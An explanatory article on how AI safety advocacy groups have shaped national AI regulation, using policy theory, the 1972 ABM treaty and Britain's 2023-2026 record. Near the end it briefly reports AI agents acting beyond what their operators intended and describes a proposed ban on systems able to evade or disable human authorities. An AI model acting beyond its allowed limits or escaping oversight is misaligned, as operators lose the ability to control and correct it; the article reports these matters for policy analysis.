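# How small AI safety groups influence national AI regulation

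## What a safety faction is and how its influence can be shown

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy covers many subjects, including copyright, discrimination, employment, military competition and catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is the possibility of very large harm from AI, for example through weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. From 2023 a small number of researchers, officials, advocates and funders in Britain, the United States, the European Union, China and elsewhere tried to obtain national rules against such harm. Most others working on AI policy put growth, competition or other harms first. Governments adopted some of the proposals for catastrophic-risk rules, took up and later dropped others, and ignored many.

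A safety faction is an organised minority of policy actors whose main aim is rules against catastrophic harm from advanced AI. The word "faction" is neutral here and could equally describe organised farmers or pensioners. Membership depends on what a person wants from government, so the faction only partly overlaps with the research field called AI safety. On the simplest definition, that field consists of all research that aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems, which would include correcting a biased hiring tool. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that this definition doesn't fit the way people in the field talk, since they tend to describe its goal in terms of catastrophes from future systems. Some researchers do use the term broadly. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) uses "AI safety" for the whole effort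 to prevent harm across a system's life, and "alignment" for the narrower technical problem of keeping highly capable systems compatible with human values.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because these models change, a law that named particular ones would soon be out of date, so lawmakers have looked for a measurable criterion instead. They usually choose a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A developer can estimate this figure before training begins, and most small firms fall far below the threshold. But the amount of computation is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is, and more efficient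 training methods weaken that relationship further.

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies, tests or advises on the risks of advanced AI. Several have changed their names, including the American one, which is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Who else wants to shape AI policy

AI companies are the best-funded participants. They lobby over cost, liability and access to markets, and some have also endorsed safety rules. Civil rights organisations and AI ethics researchers focus on existing harms, such as discrimination and surveillance, and many regard warnings of human extinction as a distraction. Trade unions care about jobs and workplace monitoring. National security officials worry about espionage, weapons and the capabilities of rival states. They may share the safety faction's interest in testing models for dangerous knowledge but also want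 faster development at home.

The line between the faction and the industry is hard to draw. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a podcast interview (Hendrix, 2024), the philosopher Émile Torres, who used to work on AI safety and now criticises the field, argued that profit is at most half the reason the leading AI companies exist. According to Torres, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic came out of the same intellectual movement as AI safety, which expected machine superintelligence to bring either utopia or ruin. Even if Torres has the proportions wrong, when a leading company and a safety group ask for the same rule, its adoption is poor evidence that the safety group had any power.

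A similar difficulty arises with security officials. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Hendrix that American policymakers fear criticism of technology because they tie technical progress to national dominance. A safety proposal that helps a government stay ahead of a rival does not raise that fear, and it may pass for reasons that have little to do with safety.

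### The network that existed by 2022

Much of the groundwork for the campaigns of 2023 dates from the decade before. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020), written by a member of one of the research centres involved, describes a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico as a landmark. The conference led to an open letter for safe and beneficial AI that over 8,000 people signed. Two years later, a meeting at Asilomar in California produced a set of principles that several thousand AI researchers signed. Between the two meetings, supporters founded OpenAI, then a non-profit, and new academic centres to study AI and its effects.

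Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, give the closest description of the network that grew from these beginnings. They argue that several overlapping groups had merged into one community. Its ideas came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good; longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future; and the study of existential risk, or threats to humanity's survival. They examined how the community forms and passes on its beliefs through web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. To show how these work together, they imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the books and forums it recommends, chooses a career because of them, and ends up building language models at a technology company. People who followed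 such paths now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, and bring a shared vocabulary and priorities with them.

Money from a few donors sped this up. In 2022 the Future Fund, the grant-making body of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, spent heavily on organisations, research and media projects in this community. Ahmed told Hendrix that some grantees were outsiders, such as computer science professors who used a grant to pay for a semester without teaching and did not ask about the project behind it. The Future Fund dissolved when FTX went bankrupt later that year. Ahmed had asked her co-authors what their study would be worth if the community had disappeared by 2023, but by 2024 she judged the community "bigger than ever".

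The safety faction still depends on a narrow group of funders. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Transformer, a publication on AI, discloses that the same foundation is its main funder. The article also describes overlapping careers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR has a founder and several researchers from frontier companies, and it has hired alumni of Coefficient Giving and other organisations close to effective altruism.

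Such closeness makes it easy to agree on a proposal and to recommend people for posts, but it also gives opponents an argument. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society complained to Hendrix that non-profits from this milieu spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress and so leave less room for other views. An article in Transformer notes the risk of groupthink, but adds that a tight social network is unsurprising in a field that worked almost alone for close to a decade. A group that asks governments to trust its expertise has reason to care about outside checking, and some evidence suggests that such checking is rare. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With ten papers and a single coder, the sample supports only a rough conclusion.

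Ahmed and colleagues studied how the community sustains itself, so their work is much better evidence of the network's means than of its results. Finding out whether the network led any government to act differently requires other methods.

### Four levels of influence

A faction's influence can reach four levels. The lowest is the agenda, where the faction gets ministers to mention its issue, a committee to hold hearings on it, or a summit to devote a session to it. The second is institutions, where a government founds a body with staff and a budget to deal with the issue. The third is rules, where the faction shapes binding requirements for companies or officials. The highest is enforcement, where an authority uses the rules, for instance by demanding documents or imposing a fine, or companies demonstrably change their conduct because they expect it to.

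Each step tends to require more consent than the one before it. A minister can decide alone to mention catastrophic risk in a speech. Passing a law requires a legislature's approval, and enforcing it requires money and officials willing to confront large companies, often after the public has lost interest. The order can vary, and a state may pass a law without creating a specialised body.

The campaign against autonomous weapons shows that a group can have much more influence at one level than at another. Belfield recounts that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in early 2013, and that by the end of that year the states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had agreed to consider the subject. About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed an open letter in support, and an informal meeting of experts became a formal group of governmental experts. Yet by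 2020 the campaign had not obtained a ban. A supporter could accurately call this a rapid success and an opponent could accurately call it a failure, because they would be judging different levels of influence.

### Four tests of a claim of influence

Advocates and their opponents both have reasons to exaggerate what a faction has done. Advocates must satisfy donors, and opponents gain from portraying the faction as a hidden lobby. Four kinds of evidence help to correct for this.

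Timing is the easiest evidence to check. If a group published its proposal after a government had announced the same plan, the proposal did not cause the plan. If the group published first, the timing shows only that influence was possible. Advocates publish far more proposals than governments adopt, so some will precede a matching decision by chance.

A faction had access if someone from it reached the person making the decision while the decision was still open. Meeting records, staff lists, testimony and interviews can establish this. The political scientist Peter Haas gave particular weight to one form of access in *Introduction* (1992), which opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. He argued that experts who gain bureaucratic power inside national administrations can make their influence last. But an official who has already made up his mind may invite experts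 who agree with him, and then their access is a result of the decision.

A third test compares the proposal with the adopted text. The strongest evidence is a shared distinctive feature, such as a numerical threshold, an unusual definition or a reporting deadline. Words such as "safety" and "risk" are not evidence of influence, because every group's drafts contain them. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) cites research on global business regulation in which legislators voted on complete rules that international policy networks had given them. In such cases the two texts match almost completely. More often, texts resemble each other because both borrow from an older law. The provisions that legislators removed are also useful evidence, since they show where the faction's opponents were stronger.

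The hardest test is estimating what would probably have happened anyway. A government might have acted because voters demanded it, because a company wanted to burden its competitors, because the security services had their own plan, or because a neighbouring country had just legislated. Haas and his contributors compared policymakers in one country over time, then compared countries where experts were active with countries where they were not. Cross recommends process tracing, the step-by-step reconstruction of a decision from documents and interviews, once the researcher has established how high the political barriers were. Cross argues that even some influence is significant where change is highly controversial. Comparing countries works less well for AI than for many older subjects, because governments watch each other closely and some of the same people advise several of them. The result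 is a judgement of probability, and a faction that passes the other three tests may still have made little difference.

### When theory expects a minority to win

In a 1984 study of US federal policymaking, the political scientist John Kingdon described three largely independent processes: problems gain and lose attention, specialists develop proposals, and the political mood and the people in office change. A policy window is a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. A focusing event, such as a sudden accident, often opens one. Policy entrepreneurs, people who invest time and reputation in promoting a policy, prepare their proposals in advance and wait for a window. Scholars of China have used the same term for experts there. The idea is familiar within the AI safety community. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which sets out strategies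 for research on existential risk, quotes the economist Milton Friedman's remark that only a crisis, actual or perceived, produces real change, and concludes that early work can affect which course people choose when the crisis comes. The weakness of Kingdon's theory is that observers usually recognise a window after somebody has used it, so a fair test has to include accidents and scandals after which no policy passed.

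Haas argued that when decision-makers do not understand a technical problem, they turn to specialists to learn what causes it, what their own interests are and what could be done. He called a network of such specialists an epistemic community if it had recognised expertise and its members shared values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Safety factions have the shared values and the policy project, but whether the wider scientific world recognises their expertise on catastrophic risk has been disputed throughout.

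Cross took earlier scholars' findings on when epistemic communities persuade others and sorted them into five groups. Belfield applied these findings to what he called the AI community, which was broader than the safety faction because it included campaigners on bias and employees who protested against military contracts.

| Condition | Belfield's judgement in 2020 | What he expected next |
|---|---|---|
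| The issue is uncertain and politically salient | Favourable: the questions were new, complex and in the news | Less novelty, but lasting complexity |
| Experts have access to decision-makers and understand the other actors | Favourable, in companies and in politics | Access would probably continue |
| Respected data exist, the subject is technical, and the experts' goals fit existing institutions | Fairly favourable: data existed on bias and on the errors of AI systems | More data, except on the human cost of autonomous weapons |
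| Experts act early or in a technocratic phase | Favourable: activism in 2015 had shaped the terms of debate | Harder, as positions became fixed and political |
| The coalition is credible and more cohesive than its competitors | Favourable in some respects | Unclear |

Belfield concluded that the opportunity for influence might be shrinking, though he thought it unlikely to disappear because jumps in capability could keep posing new problems. The second part of that forecast has proved more accurate than the first. Public and political interest in advanced AI rose steeply after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and safety groups had more opportunities for influence in 2023 than in 2020.

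Critics whom Cross reviews think the approach overstates experts' influence. Some say researchers overlook better-placed competitors and assume that experts have easy access to power. Others say experts prevail only by joining a political coalition, where they bargain like everyone else. Cross hypothesises that experts' influence depends on their internal cohesion and professionalism, because a united group of recognised professionals seems more legitimate.

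Paul Sabatier's theory explains policy change through advocacy coalitions, which are groups of organisations that share core beliefs and coordinate to change policy, typically over a decade or more. Members rarely give up those beliefs, and the balance between coalitions shifts mainly after outside events such as elections or economic shocks. On this view, a small faction has to wait for such an event or find allies with similar enough beliefs. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) argued for such an alliance between researchers worried about present harms and those worried about distant ones. They proposed that the two camps agree on particular policies without settling their theoretical disagreement, as judges with different philosophies can agree on a verdict. They warned that fighting in public would lead policymakers to see the camps as interest groups rather than experts.

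How much help a faction needs may depend on the state it is dealing with. Thomas Risse-Kappen argued in the 1990s that centralised states are hard to gain access to but act quickly once someone has it, because a few people at the top decide. He argued that access to open states is easy, but changing policy there takes a broad coalition because many people can block a decision. Cross reports that Anthony Zito, studying European acid rain policy, found that the EU has many points of access and many points at which an idea can be blocked. Zito concluded that experts do best there early, before anyone knows what the change will cost.

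### The arms-control scientists and the treaty of 1972

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system is designed to shoot down incoming nuclear warheads. In the 1950s and 1960s, a group of American scientists and strategists came to believe that such defences would make both superpowers less safe. They expected each side to respond to the other's defences by building more missiles, and thought a government that believed itself protected might be tempted to strike first. In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited each of them to two ABM sites with at most 100 interceptors per site. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) argues that this group, which it describes as an epistemic community, played a key role in creating the shared understanding behind the treaty.

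The timing is consistent with the experts having influenced Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary. Their argument was already years old when he put it to the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. Kosygin rejected it because he thought defensive weapons saved lives. Three months later McNamara announced an American ABM system despite his own doubts about it. The experts had convinced McNamara without getting the policy they wanted, and formal negotiations began only in November 1969.

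The evidence that arms controllers had access to policymakers is strong. *Adler: The Emergence of Cooperation* (2008), a set of reading notes that reproduces the main findings of Adler's article, includes the judgement that arms controllers in many cases became "full partners" of politicians, officials and military officers in making policy. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has traced how Soviet physicists met American colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, a series of meetings on nuclear dangers, and took their arguments home. A few senior members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences could reach the leadership directly. Andrei Sakharov, then still a weapons designer, wrote to the Party in 1967 to support a mutual halt to missile defence.

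The treaty's text also suggests the community's influence. Adler credits the community with specific norms and rules, methods of verification, and the ideas of reviews after signature and conditions for withdrawal. The treaty has all of these. It relies on each side's own satellites and other technical means to check compliance, provides for a review every five years, and permits withdrawal on six months' notice. It resembles the community's ideas only in its design; governments negotiated the wording line by line.

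It is less clear what would have happened without the experts. Missile defence was expensive and worked badly, and an attacker could overwhelm it cheaply with extra warheads and decoys. Residents near several American cities protested against plans to station nuclear-armed interceptors in their neighbourhood. In August 1969 the programme survived in the Senate only through the vice-president's casting vote. Both governments also had their own reasons for wanting better relations. Cost and protest alone might well have led to some limit on ABM systems. These causes do less to explain why Soviet leaders stopped believing that defence was harmless, or why the two states wrote a permanent treaty when each could simply have stopped building.

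As a rough comparison, scientists had already campaigned for international control of nuclear weapons in 1946, but the American proposal of that year, the Baruch Plan, failed. Stix and Maas attribute the later success to a high level of agreement on concrete goals, the framing of the public debate, and links with both policymakers and Soviet scientists. Relations between the superpowers had also changed, so the comparison cannot settle what caused the success. The most defensible reading follows Haas, who concluded from other cases in his volume that experts influence the form of a policy, while the distribution of power largely governs how far a state goes along with them. The arms-control scientists probably determined what kind of treaty there was, and perhaps hastened it.

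All four levels of influence appear in the case. The issue reached the agenda, the treaty was a binding rule, and it created a standing commission where the parties discussed compliance. The treaty was also enforced, though slowly. The United States objected for years to a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar violated the treaty and agreed to dismantle it. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew, as its terms allowed.

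Events in Moscow and Washington also largely fit Risse-Kappen's argument. In Moscow, a handful of well-placed academicians could influence policy because so few people made the decisions. In Washington, experts had many ways to reach policymakers, including Senate hearings, but they needed the support of senators, local protesters and eventually a president with his own reasons for a treaty. Adler also found that the American community was made up of several factions that shared common ground against their rivals. They did not have to agree on very much beyond the policy. This finding is in some tension with Cross's emphasis on cohesion.

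Safety advocates know this history. *The emergence of cooperation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends the article and likens its scientists and strategists to the effective altruism community. But movements are likely to choose successes as their models, and successes alone cannot show which conditions mattered. Stix and Maas mention a less successful example, in which nanotechnology researchers quarrelled publicly in 2003, leaving their field caricatured and missing a chance to engage politicians.

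### Conditions to look for in the cases

The theories and the treaty suggest six conditions under which a safety faction might succeed. Several tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

- A focusing event: a sudden, visible event that draws political attention to AI risk.
- Insider access: a member or ally of the faction who can reach the decision-maker, or who holds a post in government.
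- A ready proposal: a text or design that officials can adopt quickly, prepared before the opportunity arises.
- Allies with a larger base: unions, churches, parents' groups, companies or others who bring votes or money that the faction lacks.
- Weak opposition: opponents who are divided, inattentive or willing to accept the measure.
- Fit with the government's own aims: a measure that also serves prestige, security or industrial policy. Such a fit makes adoption more likely and at the same time reduces the credit that the faction can claim for it.

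## Britain, 2023 to 2026: a summit and an institute, but no law

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter also called for new regulatory authorities, certification of advanced systems and liability rules for harm. No leading laboratory paused. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) lists among the signatories Elon Musk, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell and Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor who soon afterwards took a government post, as well as the head of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The paper is an insiders' history, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that took part in many of these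 events.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers, signed it. So did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, none of whom had signed the pause letter. The statement did not commit them to any specific action. Earlier in May the three executives had met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They discussed how serious the existential risk was and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI.

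### From the white paper to the institute

Sunak's government had only just set out a quite different policy in its white paper of March 2023, which left AI models alone and asked existing regulators to supervise the uses of AI in their own sectors. Ministers thought it "premature" to regulate foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. They mentioned existential risk only briefly, describing it as high impact and low probability.

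In April ministers committed £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the COVID-19 vaccine taskforce. Its purpose was largely industrial, to build "sovereign capabilities" in AI and encourage wide adoption of safe and reliable models. The same month Hogarth published a widely read essay in the Financial Times that warned of a race to "God-like AI" and urged governments to slow it down.

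Sunak changed course in June. He announced that Britain would hold the first international AI safety summit that November, turned the Taskforce towards safety and appointed Hogarth to lead it. By September officials had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce and said that the summit would deal only with frontier AI. At the summit Sunak announced that the Taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute, a permanent body to test advanced models and the first government body of its kind. The safety faction did not have to win new money from the Treasury, because the government redirected the £100 million it had already committed.

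Sunak held back from legislation throughout. In a speech shortly before the summit, he said that only the companies building frontier models were testing them, and that the country should not let them mark their own homework. But he also said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something nobody yet fully understood.

At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised both near-term and longer-term risks, singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns for frontier AI, and affirmed that developers of powerful systems are responsible for making them safe. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio agreed to chair an international scientific report on the risks. *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful,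 Progress* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that officials did not try to agree on enforceable rules. Sunak's main announcement was that AI companies would give governments early access to their models for testing. Perrigo noted that three of the companies had already promised Britain "early or priority access" in June, and that Sunak did not explain what the new agreement added.

Sunak's team wanted to invite China because it thought an agreement without China would mean far less, but Conservative members of Parliament (MPs) who favoured a harder line on Beijing opposed the invitation. Nobody in London knew whether China would accept. It sent a delegation, which endorsed the declaration, and Chinese experts later made use of the endorsement at home. The invitation is some evidence that Sunak took the subject seriously, since it lost him support in his own party and a summit held only for prestige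 or investment would not have needed it.

### The advisers, their ties and their money

Many of the people who carried out the new policy came from the network of safety researchers and donors that formed before 2023. Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, had funded several of them or their organisations.

| Person or organisation | Part in British policy in 2023 | Ties |
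|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair of the Taskforce from June | Signed the pause letter; had invested in Anthropic and in Conjecture, an AI safety company |
| Matt Clifford | Led preparations for the summit and advised the Taskforce | Chair of ARIA, a state research agency; in June urged an effective altruism conference in London to join or second people to government |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | AI policy adviser in the technology department from April | Doctoral student of David Krueger |
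| David Krueger | Joined the Taskforce as a researcher | Cambridge professor with a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy |
| Jess Whittlestone | Adviser to the technology department, with a one-day-a-week secondment planned before the summit | Head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank whose main funder was the Survival and Flourishing Fund of the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn |
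| Center for AI Safety | Partner of the Taskforce | $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy |
| ARC Evals, now METR | Partner of the Taskforce | Its parent body had received $3.25 million from Tallinn's fund, $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy and $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation, which it promised to return |

The government disputed that effective altruism had shaped its AI policy, and a spokesperson said that Clifford was not part of the movement's core. The timing of the appointments matters more than whether the people appointed belonged to the movement. Sunak had already announced the summit when he appointed Hogarth, and the Taskforce named Krueger and its partners only in September, so they could not have used those posts to bring about the summit. But they arrived in time to influence the summit's agenda and the institute's work.

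A policy paper gives firmer evidence of influence. In July 2023, researchers from GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, together with staff of DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, proposed rules for "frontier" models. While policy was still undecided, the Centre presented the paper at 10 Downing Street to the prime minister's AI advisers and senior officials of the technology department. Within about two months, the government had adopted the distinctive term "frontier", adding it to the Taskforce's name and making frontier AI the subject of the summit.

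The paper also discussed licensing the most powerful models, but the government did not take that up. Ministers accepted the definition of the problem and a programme of testing, which they could do without imposing any duty on companies. Because company staff had helped to write the paper, we cannot tell from the shared vocabulary whether the safety researchers or the laboratories persuaded the government.

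### Other reasons for Sunak to act

Britain probably held a summit because Sunak wanted the country to have a leading international role after Brexit. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, opened the white paper by celebrating Britain's freedom, outside the EU, to make itself an "AI superpower". In June Sunak said he wanted the country to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. The idea of a summit was also older than the campaigns of 2023. In 2018 a House of Lords committee had recommended holding one in London by the end of 2019.

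That committee wanted to discuss a different subject, the ethical use of AI, and thought the real risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. Boris Johnson, as prime minister, raised extreme risks at the United Nations in 2019, when he speculated about "pink-eyed terminators" from the future, but no policy followed. A wish for national prestige explains why Britain held a summit much better than it explains why the theme was catastrophic risk, because a summit on ethics or growth would have served that wish equally well.

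The laboratories had their own interests. Their chief executives proposed British leadership to Sunak directly, and the result was a voluntary testing arrangement that they could accept. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, later praised the institute for moving as fast as a start-up. Critics of the industry regard this as regulatory capture, in which companies steer the rules meant for them. However, some of the same critics had argued that licensing would entrench the leading companies. If both licensing and voluntary testing would count as proof of capture, the absence of licensing is weak evidence of who held power. The policy certainly depended on the laboratories' consent, because the government had no legal means of obtaining their models.

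The third explanation is the power of the prime minister's office. Sunak could redirect a taskforce, send out invitations and appoint a chair without asking Parliament, and everything the safety faction obtained in 2023 came from decisions of this kind. This fits Risse-Kappen's argument about centralised states, but it also suggests that such gains may not last, since the next prime minister has the same freedom.

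Haydn Belfield, who had studied the influence of AI researchers while working at the Cambridge centre, said in September 2023 that existential risk think tanks had petitioned the government for years. He wasn't sure they had got any better at it, and thought the world had got worse. ChatGPT had made the problem visible, and an ambitious prime minister wanted an issue to take up. Without the safety faction, Britain would quite likely still have held an international event on AI in 2023 or 2024. It is much less likely that the event would have centred on extreme risks, or that £100 million meant for national AI capability would have gone to a body that tests models for dangerous abilities.

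### Whether frontier risk displaced present harms

Researchers who study discrimination and surveillance objected to the new policy as it developed. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, called the focus on existential risk a dangerous distraction from harms that AI was already causing. She wanted the government to listen to the people affected, but thought the Taskforce was built around industry voices. At Bletchley, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, told Perrigo that industry had completely captured the conversation. Vidushi Marda, a delegate from Bangalore, said that most of the civil society groups present were American or British, and that the important decisions were opaque even to people in the room.

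Whittlestone replied that she also worried about companies dominating the discussion and had pressed for more independent experts at the summit. Her think tank and the Cambridge centre both said they worked on near-term as well as long-term risks. The critics also got some of what they wanted. Kak noted that the organisers had added nearer-term harms to the agenda late in the process, which she welcomed, and both kinds of risk appeared in the declaration.

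The objection is a strong description of where ministers' attention and the £100 million went, but a weaker explanation for the lack of laws on present harms. British governments had discussed bias and transparency in AI since at least 2016, and each time they chose guidance and existing regulators over new statutes. The white paper continued that policy before Sunak showed any interest in extinction risk. If he had ignored the safety faction, campaigners against discrimination would probably have faced the same reluctance to legislate.

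### Labour's promise of binding rules

By the end of 2023 the faction had put its issue on the agenda and gained an institution, and binding rules seemed within reach. In February 2024 Sunak's ministers conceded that all countries would eventually want mandatory measures for the most capable systems, but they proposed none. Peter Kyle, technology spokesman for the Labour opposition, had mocked Sunak after the Bletchley summit as an "inaction man" who warned of grave dangers and then declined to act. Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models".

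Labour won a majority of more than 170 seats. In the King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, ministers said they would establish "appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, but they did not commit to a bill in that session. The government introduced no such bill under Keir Starmer, who was prime minister until July 2026, although its majority was so large that opponents in Parliament could hardly have stopped one.

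Ritchie and colleagues tentatively suggest that ministers feared losing investment from companies that could easily go elsewhere. Kyle's language changed in a way that supports this. As technology secretary he said that some of these companies outspent the British state on innovation, and that the government should approach them with humility and "statecraft". Labour had promised the fastest sustained growth in the G7 group of rich democracies, and its tax and borrowing rules left it few ways to improve public services apart from new technology. In January 2025 Starmer accepted almost all of the 50 recommendations of an AI Opportunities Action Plan written by Clifford, who had prepared the Bletchley summit for Sunak. Starmer wrote in his introduction that Britain would test AI "long before we regulate".

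Donald Trump's return to the American presidency that month made a British law politically riskier still, as most of the companies it would bind were American. Britain also has little leverage over them. The EU can expect firms to accept its rules to keep access to its very large market, but they might respond to strict British rules by withdrawing from Britain. Ritchie and colleagues designed their proposal around this objection. They favour a regulator that would supervise only developers using very large amounts of computation, perhaps above 10^26 operations. These developers would have to avoid intolerable risks, protect their models from theft, and give information to regulators and users. The duties would follow commitments that many companies had already made voluntarily, so complying would cost them little extra.

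By the middle of 2025, a detailed proposal existed, along with a manifesto promise, sympathetic officials and a large parliamentary majority. But the faction had no one who could punish the government for breaking the promise. The institute may even have made a law look less urgent, since companies were letting its staff test their models without one.

### From safety to security

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer, presents the change in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* as part of a sharp turn away from safety and towards the priorities of the new American administration. That month Britain and the United States both refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. The institute's public documents no longer mentioned "societal impacts" and "unequal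 outcomes", and Rachovitsa argued that it now dealt only with security risks. Ritchie and colleagues hold that the institute's fundamental objectives did not change and that ministers perhaps wanted to match an ally's language.

Both accounts can be largely right, because they concern different parts of the institute's work. Rachovitsa is mostly concerned with bias and unfair treatment, which did lose ground. Testing whether AI can help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks fits easily under "security". Loss of control fits less easily, because it can happen without a hostile outsider, but there the later record favours Ritchie and colleagues. In November 2026 the institute warned the prime minister in a letter that AI capabilities might outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. In Britain the renaming hurt those who had objected to the focus on frontier risk more than it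 hurt the safety faction.

The institute also kept its funding. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of its American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British figure. The British institute still has no legal powers. Companies decide whether its staff may see a model before release, and it cannot order anyone to act if it finds a danger.

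### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

In 2023 the safety faction worked mostly in offices and seminar rooms, and some of its members distrusted that approach. Andrea Miotti, then at Conjecture, said that year that effective altruists had mingled with AI companies and that this had made part of the movement subservient to the companies. He later founded ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, by which it means AI systems that could outcompete humanity and that nobody could control.

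ControlAI began briefing British parliamentarians in September 2024. Its staff asked for short meetings with MPs, peers or their assistants, explained why experts fear that AI could cause human extinction, took questions and invited the politician to support a brief public statement. The statement opened by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads had called the risk of extinction a global priority. The group reasoned that most politicians had never heard the argument, that an MP's office of two to five people has no time for technical papers, and that each public supporter would make the next one easier to recruit. Several MPs and assistants warned at the start that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction".

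By ControlAI's own count, one of its staff had delivered more than 140 briefings by February 2026, and more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had supported the group's statement. These figures can't be used to calculate a success rate, because some briefings were with assistants and some supporters may have been recruited in other ways. Parliament has 650 MPs and a larger number of peers, so the supporters made up less than a tenth of its members.

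Their signatures are good evidence that the subject had become respectable. An MP who signs accepts some risk of ridicule, and the mixture of parties makes it hard to dismiss the list as one party's cause. But signing is much less risky than voting against one's own government, and a member could support a statement about what experts had said without wanting any particular law. There is also no comparison group, so the effect of the briefings cannot be separated from that of the news, which became more alarming in the same months.

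The campaign then turned to legislation. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence, and to have Britain seek an international ban. ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill's definition covers any AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can displace, evade or disable the human authorities responsible. Because officials could hardly apply that test to a system nobody has built yet, the bill would let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs from which such a system might come.

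Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked the prime minister to support the bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government refused. The request for a ban drew fewer names than the earlier statement. Sobel had used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a brief case for a new law. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* says that such bills rarely pass and mostly serve to draw attention, and that without government backing this one was unlikely to progress at its second reading, set for 13 November.

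The ban also divides people who agree about the danger. GovAI's researchers want supervised development by a handful of companies. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti rejects even the slower "pacing" that several company heads endorsed in September 2026, because he thinks it would still lead to the same catastrophe. Ministers who want to do nothing can cite this disagreement. But a campaign for a ban may make licensing look moderate, and parliamentarians who have heard ControlAI's case at least know something about the subject.

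### Two committees and a new prime minister

Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer in July 2026. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had acted beyond what their operators intended. On 7 September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament how the government was responding. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) lists £115 million for AI biosecurity and for a team to respond to incidents with autonomous agents, security guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre, and a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services such as health and energy. It does not mention a bill on frontier AI.

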